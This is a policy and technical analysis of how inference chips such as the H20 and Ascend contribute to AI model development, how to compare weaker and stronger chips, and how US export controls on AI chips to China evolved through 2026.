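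Developers have since found that they can send much less. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports cutting a 14 GB transfer to 140 MB without changing the result. The method works because each update is very small and the generating chips store parameters in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds heavily. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart. A typical update might change a parameter by 0.000005, so it would take about 100 updates in the same direction to reach the next value. Most stored values therefore stay the same, and the trainer sends only those that change. A hundredfold saving would have cut Prime Intellect's 14 minutes to about 8 seconds.

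This also works for very large models. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, used reinforcement learning to turn Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, into its own coding model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how the generating clusters, which were in different places, rebuilt each new version of the model from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the finished model scored 73.7 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software, which was comparable to the best models at its release in March 2026.

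Generating rollouts also looks a lot like serving customers when seen from outside an AI data centre. Both send out text, and the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for inspections would allow it. Inspectors might notice new parameters arriving every few minutes, but compression makes that traffic small.

### Where the split breaks down

The generating chips lose time if they wait for each new version of the model, but if they continue with the old one, the trainer learns from answers that the current model might not give. Zhong and colleagues found that being one version behind made almost no difference on a 32-billion-parameter model. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss when the chips were up to four versions behind, though their model had only 1.5 billion parameters and gave short answers.

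Larger delays bring diminishing gains. In tests by Gao et al., allowing rollouts to be more than one version old shortened rounds by a factor of at most 1.22, and at two versions the model took slightly longer to reach the target score. He et al. are more sceptical of letting rollout generation and training run without waiting for each other, because this fills the training data with outdated rollouts.

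Some systems, including Cursor's, switch to the new parameters in the middle of a rollout. The KV cache then comes from the old version, and many systems recompute it by processing the whole rollout so far as prefill. For a 40,000-token rollout from a dense 70-billion-parameter model, that takes at least 19 seconds on an H20 and 3 seconds on an H800. Frequent updates therefore reduce the H20's advantage.

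Long rollouts cause more trouble than old parameters. If the trainer needs the whole batch, chips that finish early must wait for the longest answer. In He and colleagues' maths run, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generating time. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1 on 16 H20s, where the last eight or fewer of 256 rollouts took 30 to 80 percent of the generating time. Developers can cut long answers short, or start more attempts than they need and use the first to finish. Both methods favour short answers, which may teach the wrong lesson to a model that should think longer about hard problems.

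More chips don't solve this, because they add rollouts without making each one faster. Zhong and colleagues found that generation time soon stopped falling as they added chips, while the update kept getting faster. The longest answers in Alibaba's large run had 46,000 tokens. Generating one takes 38 minutes at 20 tokens per second and 11 minutes at 67. Huawei's CloudMatrix system served DeepSeek-R1 at both speeds, with far lower throughput at the higher one. If each of 320 rounds waited for one 46,000-token answer, the run would take eight and a half days at the lower speed and two and a half at the higher.

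A system by He and colleagues speeds up the rollouts with speculative decoding. A model is given the same problem many times during training and repeats much of what it wrote before, so the system uses the model's old answers as drafts. Between 75 and 95 percent of the tokens were reusable, and the whole system was up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones. An H20 would probably gain less from this than an H800 because it has less spare arithmetic capacity.

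The two groups of chips can also get different results from the same parameters. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that training and inference software use different low-level programs for the same mathematical operations, because training works on large batches and inference must process small ones quickly. Small rounding differences affect the ratio that guides each update, so the trainer may correct for changes in the model that never happened. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from their inference software too unstable to use and recomputed them all on the training chips.

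In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference between generation and the update can send a token to a different expert, so the update adjusts parameters that did not produce the answer. Cursor and the training run in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) prevent this by recording which experts each token used during generation and sending it to the same ones during the update.

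Zhong, Gao and their colleagues used Nvidia chips for both jobs. Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would probably be harder. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular inference program, is a separate project that replaces large parts of the original and only partly matches its features. A developer who generated on Ascends and trained on H800s would have to keep two sets of programs consistent through every software update.

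### Other ways that inference builds models

Developers also use models to write training data. Prime Intellect, for example, published two million worked solutions that contributors had generated with DeepSeek-R1. At 5,000 tokens each, they would total 10 billion tokens, which one decode chip could generate in about 60 days at the fastest rate measured on CloudMatrix. Generating as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on would take only about 1,000 such chips for 90 days, plus some for prefill. Developers would still have to check the text's quality.

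Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. DeepSeek used R1's answers to teach reasoning to an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, this model scored 69.9 percent on the 2024 AIME against R1's 78.6, though it has about a twentieth of R1's parameters. The developer of the smaller model needs the larger model's answers but not the chips that trained it, and can generate those answers itself if the larger model is open.

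Evaluation is inference too, since developers have to run each version of a model to see whether it has improved. Gao and colleagues tested their model every ten rounds. Agents that write training code or run experiments for AI researchers also use inference. Weak chips can contribute to all of this if they can run a good enough model fast enough.

### Longer answers and longer inputs

Reasoning models generate more output tokens for each question, and agents also process more input tokens. The average request on the marketplace OpenRouter has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), while a typical request from a coding agent has around 25,000 input tokens. The agent also makes many requests per task. Gao and colleagues give a range of 30 to 50 turns for software tasks. Over 40 turns, the agent would send a million input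 tokens, though the chips can reuse the KV cache for most of them.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 35 tokens per second or more for each user. It used a formula like Erdil's, adjusted to fit 111 results from InferenceX.

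| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The same chips generate one-fortieth as many tokens for an agent with a long history as for a user with a fairly short request.

Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day all used as much as Meta's staff or Apple's heaviest users, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, assuming the same ratio of input to output tokens as coding agents.

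Epoch AI estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. At 25,000 input tokens per request, supply was between 1.5 and 30 times the engineers' demand, so demand would overtake it in between five months and three years. At 128,000 tokens, demand may already have overtaken supply.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is rough. The figures for demand growth are based on all tokens processed by Google and by the whole industry, and a growing share of those tokens may come from small, cheap models. The supply trend counts only hardware, but software can also add a lot, as it did for the GB300 racks. Higher prices would also hold demand back. Still, chip rents rose during 2026, as one would expect if demand were growing faster than supply.

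### What this changes for export controls

In 2025 three Chinese companies ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP argued that the United States should block the sale because the export rules dated from a time when inference contributed little to building frontier models. It said synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reasoning had since made inference chips critical to that work.

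The experiments with H20s largely support this. Suppose a developer does reinforcement learning on 3,000 H800s and divides them as Alibaba did, with 500 for updates and 2,500 for generation. At the ratios from the 8-billion-parameter model, 3,750 to 6,000 H20s could replace the 2,500 H800s for maths problems, and the developer would need only the 500 H800s for updates. For tasks like the game, it would need up to about 14,000 H20s. A rule that stops the sale of H800s but allows H20s would therefore slow reinforcement learning much less than it slows pretraining.

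Someone still has to pretrain the model first. Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's model and Cursor from Moonshot's. Cursor then did some more pretraining on B300s before its reinforcement learning. A developer with mostly memory-rich chips can also build on open models, but how good the result can get depends partly on the starting model.

Growing demand has the opposite effect. A company needs the same memory-rich chips to serve its users, generate rollouts, write synthetic data and run its own agents. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that generates rollouts on chips that are serving customers, using the capacity they leave free. This makes better use of the hardware, but heavy customer use can then slow the training of the next model. Limits on the total number of chips of every kind would therefore slow development as well as deployment, and Chinese AI companies that already ration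 their services have little spare capacity for development.

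## How many weaker chips replace one stronger chip

The replacement ratio between two chips can vary widely with the workload. Replacing one H100 takes about seven H20s in prefill, but slightly less than one in decode with small batches. Any total of a company's or country's chips therefore depends heavily on the ratio chosen for each type of chip.

### One rate for training, another for inference

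In 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast how many AI chips China would acquire that year. He compared each chip with Nvidia's B300, by arithmetic speed for training and by memory bandwidth for inference.

Datasheets list memory bandwidth of 8.0 TB per second for the B300, 4.8 for the H200 and 3.2 for the Ascend 910C, so in inference one B300 counts as 1.7 H200s or 2.5 910Cs. In training, it counts as 3.8 H200s or 5 910Cs.

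The training rates are higher than the FP16 ratios, which are 2.3 H200s or about 3 910Cs per B300. They fit a measure that multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. A B300 that does 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 scores 60,000, an H200 scores 15,832 in FP8, and a 910C scores 12,032 in FP16. (With the 13,500 TFLOP/s that Epoch AI gives for the B300, the ratios fall to 3.4 and 4.5.) This measure counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic in full, so the ratio of 3.8 H200s suits a developer who trains mostly in FP4. For training in FP8, which DeepSeek used for most of V3, the ratio is 2.3. When IFP compared the H200 with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, it found no evidence yet that any developer had used Blackwell's low-precision features at scale, though it thought some might in 2026.

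Grunewald forecast about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000, and about 670,000 for inference, counting the same chips in two ways. He expected about 60 percent of the training total to come from H200s that Chinese companies would import legally, which works out to 730,000 chips. About a quarter would come from Ascends, or 400,000 chips if all of them were 910Cs. By memory bandwidth, the H200s count as 440,000 B300s instead of 190,000, and the Ascends as 160,000 instead of 80,000. A rival that owned only B300s would have the same total on both measures, so China would be about twice as strong against it in inference as in training.

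Most of the H200s did not arrive. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

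The chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 160,000 B300s for training and 360,000 for inference, roughly half of the forecast in each case. Without any H200s, the forecast would drop to about 130,000 B300s for training and 230,000 for inference, and the training figure would fall below Grunewald's range.

Grunewald may have underestimated smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of them were H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million chips, equivalent to 280,000 B300s in training. Grunewald's shares leave only about 50,000 B300 equivalents for smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad, although the SemiAnalysis figure probably covers several years.

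Grunewald also left out chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers, because the companies don't own them. That supply was large, and he thought ByteDance's biggest rented cluster alone might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer. Since 19 November, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

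### Performance in use

Grunewald's rates describe chips' peak performance. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's 910C is worth 95 percent of an H100 in inference, but DeepSeek measured 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. At 60 percent, replacing one H100 takes 1.7 910Cs. If a B300 uses its bandwidth as well as an H100 does, replacing one B300 should take four 910Cs, rather than the 2.5 calculated from bandwidth alone.

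According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, which is also a ratio of four to one. The analyst Ryan Cunningham tested this ratio in two ways for Tech Buzz China.

Cunningham first estimated that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. In the InferenceX benchmark, a GB300 rack with 72 B300 chips processed about 79 billion a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. By these figures, one B300 does the work of 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends, which Tech Buzz China rounds to three to five. It notes that the benchmark's shorter prompts and better-tuned software favoured Nvidia.

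He also modelled the whole system for three large Chinese models and found that a GB300 generates 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as an Ascend 950DT. So Liang's ratio may be slightly pessimistic for Huawei's newest chip. Both estimates rely on modelled rather than measured Ascend performance. The lower one is somewhat doubtful, because the H200 has more bandwidth and FP8 speed than the 950DT, yet in SemiAnalysis' tests on DeepSeek-R1, a GB300 in a rack produced 5.6 to 7.3 times as many tokens as an H200. Huawei's larger scale-up groups could explain part of the difference.

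Cunningham estimates that replacing one GB300 in training takes eight to ten 950DTs. In his example, pretraining a model of Kimi K3's size takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. In theory, 50,000 GB300s could finish in about five days, while 50,000 950DTs would need about 49. These times imply that each GB300 does about 1,100 TFLOP/s of useful work, roughly half its FP16 peak, and each 950DT about 113, less than a quarter of its peak. The GB300 is about ten times faster in this example because its peak speed is about 4.6 times higher and the developer can use about 2.1 times as large a share of it.

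The table shows how many weaker chips replace one B300 on each measure.

| Weaker chip | FP16 speed | Speed adjusted for number length | Memory bandwidth | Inference in use | Training in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2.3 | 3.4–3.8 | 1.7 | 5.6–7.3 (large model, GB300 in a rack) | no figure |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2.8–3.0 | 4.5–5 | 2.5 | about 4 | 8–10 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4.1–5.3 | 6.75–7.5 | 2.0 | 2.9–3.3 | 8–10 |

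For each weaker chip, replacing one stronger chip takes more chips in practice than the bandwidth ratio suggests. Grunewald's inference measure therefore overstates how well weaker chips can replace stronger ones, probably because it leaves out software and the network.

Replacement ratios are smaller when measured in dollars than in chips. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With Cunningham's ratios, replacing a $40,000 B300 would take $58,000 to $66,000 worth of 950DTs for inference and $160,000 to $200,000 worth for training.

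IFP estimates that a training cluster of Nvidia's older H200s would cost 50 percent more than an equally capable Blackwell cluster. It puts the extra cost at about 20 percent for the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip designed for China. IFP expected the Chinese government to cover much of the extra cost.

Using more of the weaker chips may take less extra power than the chip counts suggest. Tech Buzz China estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, and that the older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT.

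These ratios go out of date as each side releases new chips. Nvidia's Rubin has 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth, so matching it would take 5.5 950DTs, compared with two for a B300. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak arithmetic between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei aims in its latest roadmap for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by speeding up low-precision formats. That speedup would mainly help with work that developers can do in those formats.

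### When the ratio stays fixed and when it rises

A single ratio is only useful if it still holds after a buyer has replaced many of its strong chips. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For S strong chips and W weak ones, it is:

work done = (a × S^r + (1 − a) × W^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the strong chips count. The number of weak chips needed to replace one more strong chip is then:

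replacement ratio = a/(1 − a) × (W/S)^(1/σ)

Suppose a company has 100 strong chips and 100 weak ones, and at that mix one strong chip is worth two weak ones, so a is two thirds. The company then loses strong chips and buys weak ones to do the same amount of work. The table shows how many weak chips it needs in total.

| Strong chips left | Weak chips needed, infinite σ | Weak chips needed, σ = 2 | Weak chips needed, σ = 0.5 |
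|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 120 | 122 | 129 |
| 80 | 140 | 147 | 200 |
| 70 | 160 | 176 | 700 |
| 60 | 180 | 210 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 300 | 900 | no number is enough |

With infinite elasticity, the company always needs two weak chips to replace each strong one. With an elasticity of 2, it can replace all its strong chips, but needs an average of eight weak chips for each. With an elasticity of 0.5, replacing the first ten strong chips takes 29 weak ones, the next ten take 71, and the ten after that take 500. In this case, the company cannot do the work with fewer than 67 strong chips, however many weak ones it adds.

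Serving separate requests is close to the first of these cases. If a strong chip can serve 40 users at an acceptable speed and a weak one can serve 10, then S strong chips and W weak chips together serve 40 × S + 10 × W users. No chip waits for another, so four weak chips replace one strong chip however many the operator adds. This holds only if the weak chips can meet the required response time, because adding more chips that are too slow doesn't help.

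A replacement ratio also holds only for one kind of request. A mixed set of H800s and H20s generated rollouts faster than either kind alone at about the same cost. This could not happen if one ratio applied to every task, because the chip with the lowest cost per unit of work would always be the best choice. A fleet that loses all its fast chips therefore loses more than you would estimate from a fixed ratio.

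In a synchronized training run, the number of weaker chips needed to replace one stronger chip rises with the size of the cluster. In Google's simulation of chip failures, 150,000 chips did the useful work of 132,000, while 1.2 million did the work of 696,000 and 2.4 million the work of 960,000. On average, each chip added between 150,000 and 1.2 million contributed 54 percent of its full capacity, and each chip added between 1.2 million and 2.4 million contributed 22 percent. Since 6.7 H20s match one H100 in arithmetic, matching one more fully busy H100 would take about 12 extra H20s in the first range and about 30 in the second.

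The production function above does not fully account for cluster size. In that function, doubling both kinds of chip doubles the work done, so the work per chip depends only on the proportions of the two. In the simulation, doubling a cluster of identical chips from 1.2 million to 2.4 million raised the useful work by only 38 percent. A function for training would need a term for cluster size, though its effect would be smaller if the run were split into independent groups.

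Published estimates usually leave this effect out. Cunningham calculates that the K3-sized run would take about 27,000 950DTs for 90 days, 50,000 for 49 days or 81,000 for 30 days. These all come to about 2.4 million chip-days, so he assumes that the share of time lost doesn't rise when the cluster is three times as large. His range of 33 to 146 days for the 50,000-chip cluster covers uncertainty about failures and utilization, but not how they change with cluster size. The 81,000-chip cluster would probably take somewhat longer than 30 days.

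None of these numbers is a measured elasticity. Grunewald's ratios come from datasheets, Cunningham's from a model of the hardware and Google's goodput from a simulation, and the values of σ in the table are illustrations. To measure σ, an economist would look at how buyers respond to prices. If H200s became 10 percent more expensive relative to 910Cs, and companies then bought 20 percent more 910Cs per H200, the elasticity would be about 2. Chinese purchases would be poor data for this because they depend on what Washington and Beijing permit and on how many chips Huawei can make.

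### Why one total in H100-equivalents misleads

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's. Huawei's 910C cannot calculate in FP8, so Epoch compares FP16 speeds instead. By this method, a 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100 and Huawei's newer 950DT as about half. The 950DT therefore looks weaker, although it has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C and can calculate in FP8 and FP4.

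The number of H100s that an H20 can replace depends on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. The estimate counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s, though by memory bandwidth they would count as 1.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges this shortcoming and says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving models.

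Two fleets with equal totals can also be very different. The imaginary countries in ChinaTalk's reply to Huang, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, have 2 million H100-equivalents each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips:

- 300,000 frontier chips (Blackwells and Rubins), concentrated in a few data centres
- 600,000 H100s and H800s
- 650,000 older chips

Huaweiopolis has about 7 million:

- 50,000 frontier chips, scattered over several clusters
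- 450,000 chips of middling quality, such as the Ascend 910B
- close to 6.5 million older chips, inference chips like the H20 and general-purpose hardware

ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and that Huaweiopolis cannot, however many chips it adds. It gives three reasons: older chips lack the low-precision formats, they read memory more slowly, and a cluster with more chips has to send more data over the network.

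The argument is strong for pretraining. Huaweiopolis could not simply pool its chips, even if they were all in one place. Tech Buzz China points out that processors from different Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and that little public evidence shows anyone training one model across several makers' chips. The total therefore includes a lot of computing power that no single run could use. Still, "cannot" is too strong a conclusion to draw from this example. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model of K3's size in about seven weeks, and 950DTs are slower on paper than many of the middling chips in Huaweiopolis.

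For models that fit on a few chips, Huaweiopolis could probably serve more users than Nvidiana. ChinaTalk says Huaweiopolis would lag in inference too because its chips wait for memory, but that is true of some old chips and not of the H20. If only half of the 6.5 million chips were H20s, those alone would have the combined memory bandwidth of 3.9 million H100s. Nvidiana's whole fleet would match about 1.6 million H100s if its frontier chips were Blackwells and its older chips A100s. Huaweiopolis would need far more servers and electricity, though, and it would do badly on the very large models that run best on racks like the GB300.

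The choice of unit also changes how far behind Huawei appears to be. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone when measured by arithmetic, and 71 times when measured by memory bandwidth. A more useful count of a country's chips would include separate figures for arithmetic and bandwidth, along with the size of the largest cluster that could work on a single training run.

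## What the export rules measure and which chips they let through

In each US export rule on AI chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets thresholds for certain chip properties, and exporters need a licence for any chip that crosses them. Nvidia has twice responded with a chip for China that stays just under the thresholds and is strong in almost everything else. Until 2025, no threshold covered the memory of a finished chip, which matters most in decode.

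The table uses the arithmetic score from the comparison of B300s and H200s, which is a chip's speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format.

| Date | What needed a licence | Chips stopped | Chips that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | a score of 4,800 or more together with links of 600 GB/s or more | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | a score of 4,800 or more, or a lower score with a high performance density | A800, H800 | H20 |
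| December 2024 | HBM sold separately, above 2 GB/s per square millimetre | all HBM then in production | chips with HBM already attached |
| April 2025 | the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two | H20 | weaker chips |
| January 2026 | everything above, but BIS considers licences for scores under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | B200, B300 | H200 and AMD's MI325X, with a licence |

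### Links and arithmetic, October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence only if it both scored at least 4,800 in arithmetic and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 GB per second in total. The 600 GB figure is from the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese buyer.

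The A100 scores 4,992 and its links carry exactly 600 GB per second, so BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover that chip. Nvidia needed to change only one of the two properties to avoid the restriction. It sold the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 GB per second, and then the H800, which kept the H100's full arithmetic speed and scored more than three times the score threshold.

The rule was meant to make large training runs harder by slowing the links between chips, but DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips with a lot of engineering and few extra chips. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for about seven months. According to IFP, Nvidia announced it in March 2023, and on 23 October the US government told the company to stop exporting it immediately.

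### Arithmetic alone, October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links between chips, so a fast chip needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS's reason, quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

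Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* that limiting computing power alone is simpler than finding the right combination of computing power and link bandwidth. But he said a limit on computing power alone has to cover less powerful chips, and could catch those in video-game computers, a market worth $40 billion a year. BIS dealt with this partly by exempting some chips that are not meant for data centres, including certain high-end gaming chips, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

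The 2023 rule also gave the arithmetic score its present name, total processing performance (TPP). BIS uses the peak speed without sparsity, in whichever format gives the highest result. The H20 reaches 148 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 296 in 8 bits, and both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The rule uses both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, Nvidia could have split the H100's computing power across several smaller chips, each under the TPP limit, for buyers to connect. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell some chips in that band after notifying BIS.

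The H20 falls just below the lower band, with a TPP 32 points short of 2,400. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre processor with most of the arithmetic units switched off, which gives a density of 2.9. On a processor smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same TPP would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2. Each H20 therefore uses as much silicon as an H100 but has only 15 percent of its arithmetic speed.

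The rule no longer limited links between chips and had never limited memory, so Nvidia could keep both strong in the H20. A rule aimed at training therefore let through a chip that is better than the H100 at some kinds of inference.

### Memory sold separately, December 2024

In December 2024, BIS extended its restrictions to HBM. The rule covers memory with bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimetre, which included every type of HBM then in production. BIS mainly wanted to limit the supply for Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascends.

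The restriction on HBM did not apply to memory already attached to a processor. A Chinese company could no longer buy HBM for an Ascend, but it could still buy an H20 with 96 GB of HBM. The buyer cannot remove that memory and put it on a Chinese chip, which is presumably why BIS treated the two differently. For decode, though, it makes little difference who made the processor the memory is attached to.

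The plan had also leaked almost six months earlier, and IFP writes that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

### The order for 1.3 million H20s

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 1.3 million H20s in early 2025, a number IFP worked out from a price of about $12,000 per chip. China already had roughly one million H20s.

The H20 passed the test for chips, but a separate rule applied to clusters. US law forbids exporting chips, even ones as weak as the H20, for use in a "supercomputer" in China, which it defines as a system that can do 200 petaFLOP/s (200,000 TFLOP/s) in 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 does 74 TFLOP/s in that format, so about 2,700 of them reach the limit. IFP calculated that these would fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet including aisles, well under the 41,600 in the definition. To comply, the three companies would have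 had to divide their order among at least 494 separate clusters.

IFP argued that nobody builds data centres that way. Companies that only run models for users could do so more easily than companies that train them. But the definition depends on what a system can do and how much space it fills, regardless of its use, so a hall of servers running chatbots might also count.

IFP's other evidence was about Tencent, which had published software that mentions H20s in connection with its model Hunyuan-Large. Training that model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. This would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, so IFP thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the software's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. The case against DeepSeek is simpler, because its 2,048 H800s could do about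 1,000 petaFLOP/s in 32 bits, five times the limit.

IFP asked BIS to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new public rule. The government did this in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it required the licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was the first time that Nvidia's ability to sell a finished chip in China had depended on the chip's memory bandwidth.

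For the quarter that ended in late April, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales before the letter took effect and a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in late October.

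### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 sales to China that President Trump announced in December 2025 came with a 25 percent fee, and the announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips must enter the United States before they go to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had been refusing almost every application for such chips, but would now judge each one on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well under both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X is closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS seems to have based the limits on that chip.

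Nvidia could not design another chip to fill the remaining space, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Other conditions limit how many chips go to China and who uses them:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
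- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its cloud customers, including those who rent the chips for training or inference.

Applicants also have to report a chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either. Exports to data centres that Chinese companies run in other countries remained under the old policy of refusal.

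The new memory ceiling rules out the B200 and B300, whose memory bandwidth is 8,000 GB per second, but both are already far above the TPP limit. It also has little effect on Nvidia's smaller B30A, which has about half the B300's arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The B30A's memory is slower than the H200's, but its TPP of roughly 30,000 is too high.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures match the ratios of the B300's TPP to the H20's and to the H200's. The gap in memory bandwidth was smaller and shrank less, from 2 times to 1.7 times. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so the change helped Chinese buyers much more with pretraining and prefill than with small-batch decode.

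### What the H200s would add

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assumes that American customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs in the previous year, so the cap would allow about 890,000 to go to China. It estimates that these chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over the level IAPS projects for 2026, and its inference capacity by even more because of their memory.

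The 250 percent figure depends on a low starting point. It implies that without the H200s, China would have the arithmetic speed of at most about 350,000 H100s, but Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make more than twice that in 2026. If Epoch AI is right, the H200s would still roughly double the year's supply.

The 90-day frontier training run in the earlier example would need less than a quarter of the 890,000 H200s. According to IAPS, buying 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, had in March 2026.

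For inference, IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many users as OpenAI reports. That is 8,000 users per chip. At the best rate in SemiAnalysis' H200 results for DeepSeek-R1, each user could have about 14,000 input and output tokens a day, enough for one or two long questions. The estimate is believable for casual chat but not for agents.

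IAPS also doubts that the rule's conditions on users can work, because once the chips are in China, the exporter cannot check whether someone has moved them or whether a cloud company screens its customers. It adds that the Chinese military issues tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, so extra capacity for commercial developers could also help the military.

### The position in December 2026

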